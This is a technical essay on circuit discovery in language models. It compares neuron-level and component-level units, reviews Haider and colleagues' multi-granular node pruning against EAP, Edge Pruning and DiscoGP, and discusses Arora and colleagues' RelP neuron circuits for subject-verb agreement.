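The premise that most of a surviving block is irrelevant can be tested. Haider and colleagues report that they could remove between 73.6% and 91.1% of the hidden units on the same three tasks. These figures depend on the twin prompt, because a counterfactual patch has no effect on a neuron whose activation is the same on both prompts. Suppose that a neuron responds to "gave a drink to" and makes names in general more likely. On IOI it would behave identically on both prompts and count as irrelevant, although without it the model might not predict a name at all. The premise therefore holds for the contrast that the researcher has chosen, which is narrower than the behaviour as a whole. A neuron may also be removable only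 because another neuron can replace it.

The third premise has support for heads. Conmy and colleagues describe a small model that completes Python documentation, in which one head does different things at two token positions. ACDC could not separate the two functions because its graph used the same nodes for the head at every position. Giving each position its own node would have been enough, so the example supports finer nodes but not splitting the head into channels. Neurons can also have several functions, so the problem may recur with smaller units. A component's functions in other tasks are not a problem for a circuit that describes one task, as long as nobody reads the circuit as a full account of the component.

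Component-level researchers already accept that an explanation should omit what doesn't matter. Conmy and colleagues judge a search partly by whether it leaves out components that take no part in the behaviour, and it would be odd to apply this standard to blocks but not to the neurons inside them. This principle alone doesn't justify stopping at neurons, since a researcher could go on to prune single weights, as the DiscoGP method does. Haider and colleagues object that pruning weights rarely removes whole neurons, because a neuron stays active until all its incoming weights are gone. A better reason to stop at MLP neurons is that the nonlinearity makes them privileged units. Attention channels are not privileged in this way, so the argument for a finer unit is stronger for MLP blocks than for heads.

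### A block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores

For linear attribution scores, it is possible to work out exactly what a coarse unit hides. Let *a*ᵢ be the activation of neuron *i* on the original prompt, *a*ᵢ′ its activation on the twin, and *d*ᵢ the fixed vector that the down-projection gives it. The block's output is

*y* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *d*ᵢ + *b*

with a constant *b*. Let *g* be the gradient of the task score with respect to *y* on the original prompt. The attribution score of the block, with the sign chosen so that a positive value marks a unit whose removal would lower the task score, is

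*S*(block) = (*y* − *y*′) · *g* = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ′)(*d*ᵢ · *g*)

The constant cancels in the subtraction. Neuron *i* affects the task score only through *y*, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to *a*ᵢ is *d*ᵢ · *g*. Each term of the sum is therefore the attribution score of one neuron, and

*S*(block) = Σᵢ *S*(neuron *i*)

The same holds for edges if *g* is the gradient with respect to what a later node reads. When that later node is also an MLP block, its gradient is a sum over the receiving neurons, so the score of a single edge between two blocks in GPT-2 small is a sum of about 9.4 million neuron-to-neuron terms. Edge Pruning depends on a similar sum, because the gradient that adjusts a mask is the difference *y*ⱼ − *ỹ*ⱼ multiplied by the gradient at the receiving node. All the neurons behind the edge are therefore summarised in a single number.

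A head's score is likewise the sum of its channels' scores. A change of axes inside the head alters how that sum is divided among the channels but not the sum itself, which is another reason to trust the head's score more than the scores of its channels.

This result applies to signed scores, but EAP ranks edges by absolute value, and the absolute value of a sum can be far smaller than the sum of the absolute values. The result also applies only to estimated effects. The real effect of patching passes through later nonlinearities, so the real effects of single neurons need not add up to the block's real effect. Three invented blocks serve as examples. In the first two, the task score responds linearly to the neurons.

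| Block | Drop in task score when each neuron is patched alone | Drop when the whole block is patched | Attribution score of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing neurons | 2.0 for one, −1.9 for another | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One active neuron | 2.0 for one, 0 for the other 3,071 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Redundant neurons | 0 for each of two | 2.0 | 0 |

An MLP block can score near zero even when its neurons have large effects, because opposing effects cancel. For example, one neuron's activation is 3.0 on the original prompt and 1.0 on the twin, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the task score, so its attribution score is (3.0 − 1.0) × 1 = 2.0. A second neuron's activation goes from 2.0 to 0.1, and each unit subtracts 1, so its score is (2.0 − 0.1) × (−1) = −1.9. If no other neuron changes, the block scores 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1. A search over blocks with a cutoff of 0.5 would drop it, although a search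 over neurons might rank these two above everything else in the model.

The circuit stays faithful without the block because the two neurons cancel, but the explanation then omits two strong computations that the model performs. The circuit can also become unfaithful on prompts where the second neuron is inactive, since the block then contributes 2.0. A search over neurons can go wrong too. If it keeps the first neuron and drops the second, the circuit scores 1.9 higher than the full model.

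Kramár and colleagues describe a different kind of cancellation, in which a single neuron raises the task score directly and lowers it through later layers. For one neuron that attribution patching had missed, the direct effect was 12.2 times as large as the total. With the total scaled to 1, the indirect effect is −11.2, so a 9% error in estimating it can reduce the estimated total to zero. The neuron's score is then wrong, whereas a block with opposing neurons gets a low score because its total effect really is small. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero and averages the absolute values. They also found that a node's effects often cancel across prompts, so they take the absolute value for each prompt before averaging. Neither step recovers opposing neurons if the node is a whole block, because both take the absolute value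 after summing over all the block's neurons.

Suppose one neuron in an MLP block scores 2.0 and the other 3,071 score 0. The block scores 2.0, so the search keeps all 3,072 neurons in the circuit, though only one matters. Haider and colleagues have this case in mind. But the block would also score 2.0 if 2,000 of its neurons scored 0.001 each. The block's score can't distinguish these cases, so a component-level circuit gives no evidence about whether a behaviour depends on a few neurons or on most of them.

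**Redundant neurons.** Two neurons have activation 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the twin, and the rest of the model turns them into the task score

*m* = 2 × [1 − ReLU(1 − *a*₁ − *a*₂)]

When both neurons are active, *m* is 2. Patching either one leaves *m* at 2, but patching both lowers it to 0. Patching one neuron at a time therefore makes each look irrelevant, while patching the whole block shows the full effect. Attribution scores miss the effect for both the single neurons and the block, because the function is flat when both neurons are active. The gradient is therefore zero, which makes each neuron's score and their sum zero.

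Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with this kind of function, an OR gate, using two heads as the inputs. ACDC deleted the first head it tested, because the second was sufficient, and then had to keep the second. A gradient-based method found neither head. Inside an MLP block, a greedy search over neurons would make the same mistake as ACDC, returning only one of two redundant neurons. Keeping the block whole retains both. The backup heads of the IOI circuit show that redundancy also exists between components, so coarse units protect only against redundancy within a single unit.

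### What a coarse circuit can still explain

A coarse circuit may be enough for the many questions about where information goes in a model. In an ACDC circuit for gendered pronouns with separate nodes for different token positions, the layer 7 MLP block at the word "is" has more incoming edges than any other node. Two later heads attend to that word and raise the logit of the correct pronoun. Conmy and colleagues take this as early evidence that the model gathers information about the name at an intermediate word before using it. Identifying the neurons in that block would reveal more about how the model represents gender, but would add little to the finding about where the information goes.

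Comparisons between circuits are less reliable when the units are coarse. Bhaskar and colleagues studied how CodeLlama-13B evaluates expressions such as "(not False) and True". They looked for one circuit for prompts with an instruction and another for prompts with worked examples. The circuits had 1,041 and 1,464 of the model's 3.9 million edges, respectively, and shared 653. The shared edges alone reached 72.5% accuracy with an instruction and 68.3% with examples, compared with 82% and 89.3% for the full model. The two kinds of prompt plausibly rely on shared mechanisms, but the size of the units weakens the evidence. The prompts could use different neurons in the same MLP block, and the circuits would still share every edge into and out of it.

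A faithful circuit is evidence that the model can do the task with everything outside the circuit patched, but not that every neuron inside contributes. A researcher can keep a whole block without claiming that all its neurons matter, so a coarse circuit isn't false just because some of them don't. But this doesn't justify how papers report circuit size. High edge sparsity means that few connections between components remain, but it doesn't measure how much computation remains inside them. Edge Pruning's circuit for IOI, for example, still has all twelve MLP blocks connected, so it contains all 36,864 MLP neurons.

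Finer circuits are not necessarily easier to understand. A search that removes 73.6% of the hidden units on IOI still leaves about 9,700. Bhaskar and colleagues already find circuits with hundreds of edges between components hard to interpret. A longer list of smaller units helps only if someone can say what the units do. Kramár and colleagues, who use neurons as nodes in their main neuron experiments, caution that splitting a signal into neuron contributions may not produce meaningful parts.

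An analyst can also start with coarse units and divide only the ones that matter. Kramár and colleagues tested a version of this by patching random groups of nodes, then smaller groups within those that had large effects. If only one of GPT-2 small's neurons mattered, dividing each group into three would find it in about 29 runs instead of 36,864. This method relies on a group's effect being roughly the sum of its members' effects. If two neurons in a group had opposing effects, these would cancel and the search would miss both neurons, just as it would if they were patched together in an MLP block.

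## Learning which blocks, heads and neurons to keep

A circuit search can avoid choosing one size of unit in advance by attaching a mask to every block, head and neuron and training all the masks together. It can then remove a whole block in one layer and only some of a block's neurons in another. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues introduced such a method in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (December 2025) and added the word "Causal" to the title in a later revision.

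### Masks at six levels

The method gives every unit a mask *m* between 0 and 1. In GPT-2 small, the units are:

| Unit | Number of masks |
|---|---|
| Attention block (all twelve heads of a layer) | 12 |
| Attention head | 144 |
| Attention channel | 9,216 |
| MLP block | 12 |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 |
| Coordinate of an MLP block's output | 9,216 |

These add up to 55,464, one fewer than the 55,465 trainable parameters that Haider and colleagues report. The total is too small to include separate masks for each token position, so each unit is kept or removed at all positions together. The masks on attention channels and output coordinates act along axes that the architecture does not single out, so the numbers of channels and coordinates in a circuit mean less than the number of neurons.

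At each training step, the program runs a prompt and its twin. The twin passes through the unaltered model and supplies a counterfactual activation *h̃*ᵢ for every unit *i*. In the other run, unit *i* passes on

*m*ᵢ *h*ᵢ + (1 − *m*ᵢ) *h̃*ᵢ

where *h*ᵢ is the activation that the unit computes from its inputs. Those inputs already contain the mixtures from earlier units, so each mask adapts to the others during training.

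An MLP neuron's activation passes through three masks before it reaches the residual stream, namely its own, an output coordinate's and the block's. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 on the prompt and 1.0 on the twin, and the down-projection adds it unchanged to one output coordinate. If the neuron's mask is 0.5, the coordinate receives 2.0. If the coordinate's mask is also 0.5, it passes on 1.5, halfway between 2.0 and the twin's 1.0. The original difference of 2.0 between the prompts has shrunk to 0.5, which is 2.0 multiplied by both masks. If the block's mask is zero, no difference gets through and the masks inside the block have no effect.

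### From soft gates to a circuit

The final circuit needs masks of exactly 0 or 1, but gradient descent needs values that it can change gradually. Haider and colleagues use the hard-concrete distribution, as Edge Pruning does. Each gate has one trainable number, log α. At every step the program draws a random *u* between 0 and 1 and computes

*s* = sigmoid[(log *u* − log(1 − *u*) + log α) / β]

*m* = min(1, max(0, *s*(ζ − γ) + γ))

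The constant β controls how smooth the gate is. Since γ is below 0 and ζ above 1, the second line stretches *s* slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips it. The gate can therefore be exactly 0 or exactly 1 on some draws, while the gradient still shows in which direction to move log α. The probability that the gate is not zero has a simple form:

P(*m* > 0) = sigmoid[log α − β log(−γ/ζ)]

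Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of open gates, which the training can push down.

After training, the method sets a mask to 1 if log α exceeds β log(−γ/ζ) and to 0 otherwise. In other words, a unit stays if its gate was more likely than not to be open. With γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1 and β = 2/3 as example settings, the cut-off for log α is about −1.6:

| log α | Probability that the gate is open | Mask at *u* = 0.5 | Final mask |
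|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 0.50 | 1 |
| −1 | 65% | 0.12 | 1 |
| −3 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The gate in the middle row typically let through 12% of its unit's own activation during training, but the final circuit lets through all of it. If many gates end up in this range, the final circuit can behave differently from the soft version that training optimised.

Removing a component also removes the components inside it. When the mask of an MLP block is 0, the method also sets the masks of its neurons to 0, whatever their trained values. The published neuron counts therefore include neurons that were removed only because their block was removed.

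### The loss

The revised version trains the masks on a loss with three terms:

loss = (1 − λ)(faithfulness term + task term) + λ × sparsity term

The faithfulness term is the KL divergence between the full model's output distribution and the circuit's. The task term compares the circuit's output for the right answer with its output for the wrong one. The sparsity term penalises open gates. Haider and colleagues normalise it within each level so that the 36,864 neurons don't outweigh the twelve MLP blocks. They train on 200 prompts for IOI and 150 for each of the other two tasks.

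The faithfulness and task terms can conflict, because a circuit that favors the right name more strongly than the model does may score well on the task term while reproducing the model less exactly. In one of their IOI runs on GPT-2, the circuit's logit difference was 7.92. The full model averaged 3.56 on the prompts of Wang and colleagues. Those prompts use different templates, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the circuit favors the right name too strongly.

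The coefficient λ sets the balance between size and fidelity. Haider and colleagues use a few preliminary runs to choose a value from 0.7 to 0.95 for each task and model. Performance on GPT-2 holds steady until λ reaches about 0.975 and then drops sharply, while for Llama 3.2 1B the drop comes at about 0.85. The pruning percentage therefore depends on the chosen λ, and another value could give a larger or smaller circuit that also does the task.

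### DiscoGP: masks on weights and edges

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, had already trained masks on both single weights and edges between components. Their algorithm, DiscoGP, replaces whatever it removes with zero. Its loss rewards the circuit for giving the answer that the full model would give and penalises open masks. A further term encourages completeness by training the complement (the model with the circuit cut out) to spread its probability evenly over the possible answers. Haider and colleagues include no such term in their loss, and their metrics cover what the circuit can do but not whether the model fails without it.

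On IOI, Yu and colleagues report a circuit that chose the right name every time with 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the edges. The rest of the model chose correctly 49.2% of the time, about chance. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) still describes DiscoGP as state of the art among methods that learn a circuit by optimisation.

Yu and colleagues prefer setting edges to zero because they think patching removes too little. For IOI, the cosine similarity between what an edge carries on an ordinary prompt and on a corrupted one was 0.996, compared with 0.597 when the second prompt was an unrelated sentence. They conclude that a patched edge may still carry much of the information needed for the task. When they ran an ACDC circuit for IOI with the edges outside it set to zero, its accuracy was 51.6%.

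Neither result is decisive evidence against patching. Two IOI prompts differ only in a few names, so their activations should be very similar even if the small difference determines the answer. ACDC also selects edges for runs in which every other edge keeps its value from the twin prompt. Replacing those values with zeros removes what the two prompts have in common, including the information that a name should come next. The 51.6% result shows that the circuit depends on this shared information, but the circuit may still contain the right edges for choosing between the names.

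### Results on GPT-2 small

Haider and colleagues compare their method with edge attribution patching (EAP), Edge Pruning and DiscoGP. The table gives the percentage of each kind of unit that each method removed.

| Task | Method | Heads | Attention channels | MLP blocks | MLP neurons | MLP output coordinates | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | EAP | 19.4 | 19.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.7 |
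| | Edge Pruning | 43.1 | 43.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.8 |
| | DiscoGP | 59.0 | 79.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 98.5 |
| | Node pruning | 76.4 | 84.6 | 50.0 | 73.6 | 59.9 | 93.7 |
| Gendered pronouns | EAP | 26.4 | 26.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93.7 |
| | Edge Pruning | 72.2 | 72.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.9 |
| | DiscoGP | 13.9 | 13.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 95.8 |
| | Node pruning | 77.8 | 86.5 | 75.0 | 91.1 | 86.3 | 94.7 |
| Greater-than | EAP | 21.5 | 21.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.0 |
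| | Edge Pruning | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.8 |
| | DiscoGP | 70.8 | 82.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 98.6 |
| | Node pruning | 93.8 | 95.2 | 50.0 | 90.9 | 83.7 | 99.2 |

The three circuits are distributed differently across layers. The greater-than circuit has nine heads and includes nothing from layers 2 to 5. The pronoun circuit has heads in ten layers but MLP blocks in only three (layers 0, 3 and 7). The IOI circuit has heads in six layers and MLP blocks in six, and only layers 0 and 5 have both.

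On IOI, 9,735 of the 36,864 MLP neurons remain. Removing six whole blocks accounts for 18,432 of the 27,129 missing neurons, about two thirds. The six surviving blocks keep 53% of their neurons, while the share kept in surviving blocks is 36% for gendered pronouns and 18% for greater-than. Greater-than therefore provides far stronger evidence than IOI that only a few neurons inside a block are needed for the task.

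The node-pruned IOI circuit from Haider and colleagues ranks the right name above the wrong one on 95.8% of test prompts, against 95.2% for Edge Pruning. With the 1,000 test prompts they describe, the gap is six prompts and could easily be chance. But the node-pruned circuit's KL divergence from the full model is 0.466, against 0.169 for Edge Pruning. On average (as a geometric mean), a token drawn from the full model's distribution is 1.6 times less probable under the node-pruned circuit than under the full model, and 1.2 times less probable under the Edge Pruning circuit. The smaller set of units preserves the choice between the two names but reproduces the rest of the model's output less well.

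### How fair the comparison is

The zeros for MLP neurons in the table result largely from how the baselines work. EAP and Edge Pruning cannot remove part of an MLP block. Haider and colleagues count a component as removed only if it has lost all its connections, and for a head they look at the connections to its value input. An MLP block that keeps one connection therefore counts as 3,072 surviving neurons.

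DiscoGP can delete weights inside a block, but its loss does not specifically reward deleting all the weights of one neuron. Each hidden unit in GPT-2 small has 768 incoming weights. If 1.79% of the weights survived at random, each neuron would keep about 14 on average, with roughly a one-in-a-million chance of keeping none. On the greater-than task, DiscoGP's neuron sparsity comes entirely from two MLP blocks that it removed whole.

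These comparisons show that the other methods do not examine neurons, but they do not show that node pruning is the best way to select them. Attribution patching with each neuron as a node would be a closer comparison. Kramár and colleagues had already tested that method, but Haider and colleagues do not include it.

Counting edges puts node pruning at a disadvantage, because Haider and colleagues have to assume that all the surviving units are connected. On IOI, this gives 2,066 edges between the surviving heads and blocks, out of 32,923 in the full model, but the circuit probably needs fewer. (*Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) counts 32,491 edges for the same model, because it leaves out the 432 links inside heads.) The percentages for the baselines correspond to about 1,720 edges for Edge Pruning, 1,070 for EAP and 500 for DiscoGP. On greater-than, node pruning has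 the fewest edges despite the disadvantage, about 260.

To find out which connections matter, Haider and colleagues ran edge pruning on the circuits node pruning had found. On IOI, the share of removed edges rose from 93.4% to 97.1%, and accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.1%. On gendered pronouns, the share rose from 95.2% to 98.8%. DiscoGP removed more edges on IOI (98.5%) and Edge Pruning removed more on pronouns (98.9%), although Haider and colleagues write that their results beat the baselines. The IOI circuit they started from had higher accuracy than the one in the main comparison (98.4% against 95.8%) but worse KL divergence (0.644 against 0.466), so the results on GPT-2 vary noticeably from run to run.

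Node pruning has a clearer advantage in memory use. With node masks, all later units receive the same mixture, so the program only has to keep two running streams, while Edge Pruning has to store every component's output.

| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 21 seconds | 72.8 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 seconds | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 seconds | 17.6 GB |
| Node pruning | 350 seconds | 6.3 GB |

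The memory figure for EAP is high because Haider and colleagues loaded the whole dataset as one batch. The program would need far less memory if it added up the scores over smaller batches. The memory saving over DiscoGP is a factor of 2.8, slightly less than the "at least 3×" that Haider and colleagues give in the abstract of the revised version. The times for EAP and Edge Pruning are the same as those in the paper by Bhaskar and colleagues and probably come from it, so a difference in hardware may explain part of the gap in speed.

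### Larger models and repeated runs

Haider and colleagues also pruned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and two Llama models, without baselines. Their layer-by-layer tables give these totals for IOI:

| Model | Heads left | MLP neurons left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 34 of 144 (24%) | 9,735 of 36,864 (26%) |
| GPT-2 XL | 260 of 1,200 (22%) | 83,706 of 307,200 (27%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58 of 512 (11%) | 23,193 of 131,072 (18%) |
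| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 of 1,024 (9%) | 93,803 of 458,752 (20%) |

They conclude that larger models can be pruned at least as heavily as smaller ones. In the Llama models this is true of heads, but on IOI the larger model keeps a slightly bigger share of its neurons, and on gendered pronouns both models keep about 19%. The number of neurons kept therefore grows with the model even though the task stays the same. Part of this growth may come from the choice of λ.

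In GPT-2 XL, the greater-than circuit keeps attention in only four of the 48 layers, with all 25 heads in each. The method found no finer structure in those layers, although the circuit for the same task in GPT-2 small has nine heads in five layers.

Haider and colleagues tested stability by repeating the IOI search on Llama 3.2 1B with five random initialisations of the masks. Fidelity, choice of heads and the share of units removed in each layer were all highly consistent across runs. This is good evidence that the choice of heads is stable, but weaker evidence for the neurons, since two runs can each keep 1,500 neurons in the same layer without keeping the same ones. The test also does not cover GPT-2, where the two published IOI runs differ.

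They then examined the 58 heads in the Llama circuit to see whether they do the same jobs as the heads in the hand-found GPT-2 circuit. For each head, they measured how strongly it attends to either name and what its output adds directly to the logits. Several heads in the last two layers attend to the right name and raise its logit, as name movers do. Other parallels are looser. The heads they call "S-inhibitors" attend to the repeated name and lower its logit directly, whereas the S-inhibition heads of Wang and colleagues work indirectly, by turning the name movers' attention away from that name. A measure of direct effects cannot detect this indirect role. Two heads in layer 15 (numbers 6 and 13) appear first as attending to the repeated name and later as attending to the right one.

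### The pruned IOI circuit and the hand-found one

The node-pruned IOI circuit for GPT-2 small has no attention in layers 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11. Eight of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified are in those layers.

| Class | Lost with their layer | In layers where some heads remain |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | none |
| Duplicate token | none | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 |
| Induction | 6.9 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 |
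| S-inhibition | 8.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 7.9 |
| Name mover | none | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name mover | 11.10 | 10.7 |
| Backup name mover | 11.2, 11.9 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 |

Haider and colleagues list how many heads remain in each GPT-2 layer but not which ones, so some of the other 18 may be missing too.

The loss of the three heads in layer 11 is easy to explain. Backup heads aren't needed while the name movers are present, so a search for a small circuit tends to drop them, and the task term favours removing negative name movers. Removing the negative name movers might also help explain the high logit difference and the poor KL divergence. Edge Pruning, which trains on the KL divergence without a task term, keeps connections to eleven of the twelve heads in layer 11.

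The losses in the earlier layers are more surprising. When Wang and colleagues removed both previous-token heads from their circuit, its logit difference fell from about 3.1 to 1.31. The disagreement most likely comes from the choice of twin prompt. Wang and colleagues' three-name averages remove both signals that the S-inhibition heads carry, the repeated name and its position. Bhaskar and colleagues instead fill the same template with names from another example, which changes the names but keeps the repeated one in the same place. Haider and colleagues use the same kind of 30-template data and probably build their twins the same way.

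If the twin prompt has other names in the same positions, a head that encodes only the position of the repeated name has nearly the same output on both prompts, so pruning it does almost no harm. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this when they patched the induction and duplicate-token heads with values from such prompts. The effect was less than 8% of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads, compared with at least 88% when they changed the position instead. The previous-token heads matter for IOI because the induction heads depend on them, so pruning them might also do little harm. For the S-inhibition heads, new names in the same positions lowered the logit difference only from 3.55 to 2.45.

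If this explanation is right, the pruned circuit performs a narrower task than the hand-found one, because the patched heads still supply the position of the repeated name. Rerunning the search with twins that swap the order of the two names would test the explanation. Heads in layers 2, 4, 6 and 8 should then reappear in the circuit.

Two other differences between the set-ups affect the comparison. Wang and colleagues treat a head at each token position as a separate node, whereas the masks of Haider and colleagues cover all positions. With these masks, a head that matters at one position must be kept at every position, which could explain some of the extra heads but not the missing ones. Wang and colleagues also left every MLP block running, so their circuit never had to work with some of those blocks patched.

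The IOI circuit keeps 24% of the attention heads and 26% of the MLP neurons, though Haider and colleagues describe it as dominated by MLP computation. It does rely on MLP neurons more than the other two circuits, which keep only about 9% of them, but only attention can carry a name to the end of the sentence. The circuit in their later tables includes six of the twelve MLP blocks, those in layers 0, 1, 5, 6, 8 and 11, although they wrote at first that all MLP blocks are essential for IOI. Layer 0 keeps the most neurons, which fits the ablations of Wang and colleagues, in which the first MLP block mattered most.

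## Tracing circuits through MLP neurons

Haider and colleagues' learned masks kept about 94,000 MLP neurons in the IOI circuit of Llama 3.1 8B. This seems to confirm an old belief that neurons make poor circuit units because so many of them are polysemantic. That belief led Marks, Rager and colleagues to build their circuits from SAE features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), and their subject-verb agreement benchmark became a standard way to compare features with neurons.

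Arora and colleagues question the evidence behind this belief. Earlier comparisons used MLP output coordinates as the neuron baseline, and most circuit tracing relied on integrated gradients, which are noisy in deep models. When they changed both the baseline and the attribution method, they found neuron circuits as small as SAE circuits.

### The agreement experiment

The benchmark has one simple kind of sentence ("The parents") and three harder ones, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts to find a circuit and 40 held-out pairs to test it. They scored every node, kept the *k* highest-scoring ones, replaced the activations of all the others with their averages, and measured faithfulness and completeness for many values of *k*.

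The model was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. "The secretaries near the cars" is six tokens long, including the marker at the start of the text, so the search has about 2.75 million candidate neuron nodes.

The first change, from output coordinates to hidden units with their privileged axes, made circuits about 100 times smaller. This is partly because the scores of hidden units vary more and have more extreme values, so a few top nodes account for more of the total effect. The top hidden units are also spread more evenly across the layers, while the top output coordinates are almost entirely in the last two. The reduction was about the same in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google. The result favours only hidden units, since circuits of output coordinates remain as large as before.

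### How RelP assigns scores

With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues averaged the gradient at ten points between a node's values on the two prompts, which took ten backward passes. They then switched to relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one. They developed the method at the same time as Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) and took its name from that group's paper, *RelP*.

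Let *v* be a node's activation on the original prompt, *v*′ its activation on the twin and *m* the task score. Then

RelP(*v*) = (*v* − *v*′) × ∂*m*ᵣ/∂*v*

where *m*ᵣ is the task score in a replacement model. The replacement model gives exactly the same output on the original prompt, but its backward pass treats some quantities as constants:

| Operation | What it computes | What RelP freezes |
|---|---|---|
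| Normalisation | the stream divided by its root mean square | the root mean square |
| SiLU, the nonlinearity in the MLP | *g* × sigmoid(*g*) | sigmoid(*g*) |
| Attention | a weighted average of value vectors | the attention weights |

After this freezing, the only remaining nonlinear step is the multiplication inside Llama's gated MLP. A neuron's activation is *s* × *g* × *u*, where *g* is its gate input, *u* is its up-projection output and *s* is the frozen sigmoid. Because *g* and *u* both depend on the residual stream, multiplying inputs by gradients counts the product twice. The half rule corrects this by halving every gradient that passes through the multiplication.

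This made-up example uses full activations instead of differences from a twin. An earlier neuron, A, supplies all of a neuron's *g*, which is 2.2, and another, B, supplies all of its *u*, which is 2. The sigmoid of 2.2 is about 0.9, so the neuron's activation is about 0.9 × 2.2 × 2 = 3.96.

| | Gradient × input, no freezing | Sigmoid frozen | Frozen, with the half rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.83 | 3.96 | 1.98 |
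| B | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1.98 |
| Sum | 8.79 | 7.92 | 3.96 |

Only the scores in the last column add up to the activation they are supposed to explain. If each unit of this activation adds 0.5 to the logit difference, the neuron scores 1.98, which is split equally between A and B, at 0.99 each. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer. Arora and colleagues call this property completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit. Their proof covers scores that use full activations, as in the example.

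RelP freezes the attention weights, so its scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work this way. If neurons with such effects were important for agreement, however, the circuits would fail the faithfulness test, because that test runs the original model with nothing frozen.

Some independent evidence supports the scores. Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and ordinary attribution patching with real patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models from four families. RelP came closer to the real effects, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs, though Arora and colleagues apply it to a different site, the hidden layer. The advantage disappears for whole components. On the MIB benchmark with Llama 3.1, RelP and plain edge attribution patching both average 0.08 on the measure of distance from perfect faithfulness.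 This suggests that RelP's benefit depends on what it scores, and that the result for neurons does not carry over to heads and blocks.

### What 200 neurons can do

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neuron nodes reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four kinds of sentence. Those 200 are about one in 14,000 of the nodes in the six-token sentences. RelP improved the circuits of SAE features on MLP outputs only slightly and did not improve those on the residual stream, so the neuron circuits now performed about as well as the SAE circuits.

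Counting nodes probably favours the SAE circuits. An SAE's error term at one layer and position can count as one node even though it is a vector of 4,096 numbers, while a neuron node is always a single number. However, the experiment used publicly available SAEs, and better ones might give smaller circuits. Making the SAEs about four times wider made little difference in Gemma 2 2B. The evidence for parity also comes from a single grammatical behaviour, and the held-out sentences follow the same regular templates as the training sentences.

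A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues inspected a 500-node circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". Middle-layer neurons at the subject and the preposition after it encode whether the subject is singular or plural. One of these, neuron 4140 in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages. Late-layer neurons at the last word before the verb encode the grammatical number of the coming verb. But many automatic descriptions of high-scoring neurons have no evident connection with subject-verb agreement, and one mentions the word "intellectually". Either these neurons do something that is missing from the descriptions, or their contribution to agreement is incidental to what they usually respond to.

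The circuit also leaves out how information moves between tokens. The information that "secretaries" is plural has to reach "cars", three tokens later, and only attention can carry it there. Attention should keep running during the test, because mean ablation by definition replaces only nodes outside the circuit, and here only neurons are nodes. Arora and colleagues do not state this outright. If this is right, the 200 nodes are tested with every attention head working. The faithfulness formula subtracts what the heads can do when all neurons are at their averages, but not what they contribute when the circuit's neurons are active.

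For these reasons, 200 cannot stand beside the 94,000 neurons that learned masks kept in the same model.

| | Arora and colleagues | Haider and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | subject-verb agreement | IOI |
| A neuron counts | once per token position | once for all positions |
| Attention | apparently intact | pruned together with the neurons |
| Outside the circuit | average activations | activations from the twin prompt |
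| What the circuit must match | a difference between two logits | the whole output distribution, plus the right choice |
| Size depends on | a cut-off in a ranked list | the weight λ on sparsity |

The counting rule inflates the smaller figure, the one for the agreement circuit, because it counts a neuron once for each position where it appears. Neuron 12056 in layer 19, for example, appears at three positions and counts three times. Most of the other differences make the agreement circuit easier to keep small. Activations from a twin prompt push the model towards the wrong verb, whereas activations averaged over singular and plural subjects fall somewhere between the two cases. Matching one logit difference is also easier than matching the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Running the masks on the agreement benchmark, with attention left unchanged and average activations used outside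 the circuit, would make the two counts comparable.

Even studies that report the same metrics may count different things. In one circuit experiment, Jafari and colleagues excluded the first third of each circuit from evaluation because early layers mostly process particular words that may not recur in the test set.

### Data without twins, and edges

Because most text does not come in matched pairs, Arora and colleagues repeated the search without twin prompts, using zero as the baseline so that a node's whole activation multiplies the gradient. Hidden units still gave considerably smaller circuits than the other choices, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. The ordering also held when they replaced ablated nodes with zeros. Removing the need for paired prompts makes the method usable on a wider range of data, but the task score was still the logit of the right verb minus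 that of the wrong one, so the researcher had to know which two answers to contrast.

To rank the edges among the thousand or so highest-scoring neurons, they measure how much of the final score passes from one neuron to another:

flow from *s* to *t* = (share of *t*'s activation that comes from *s*) × (score of *t*)

In the invented example, A accounts for 1.98 of the neuron's 3.96, or half. The neuron's score is 1.98, so the flow from A is half of that score, 0.99. Blocking the gradient at MLP blocks between the two neurons gave the best results. The flow then measures only A's direct effect, excluding paths through other neurons.

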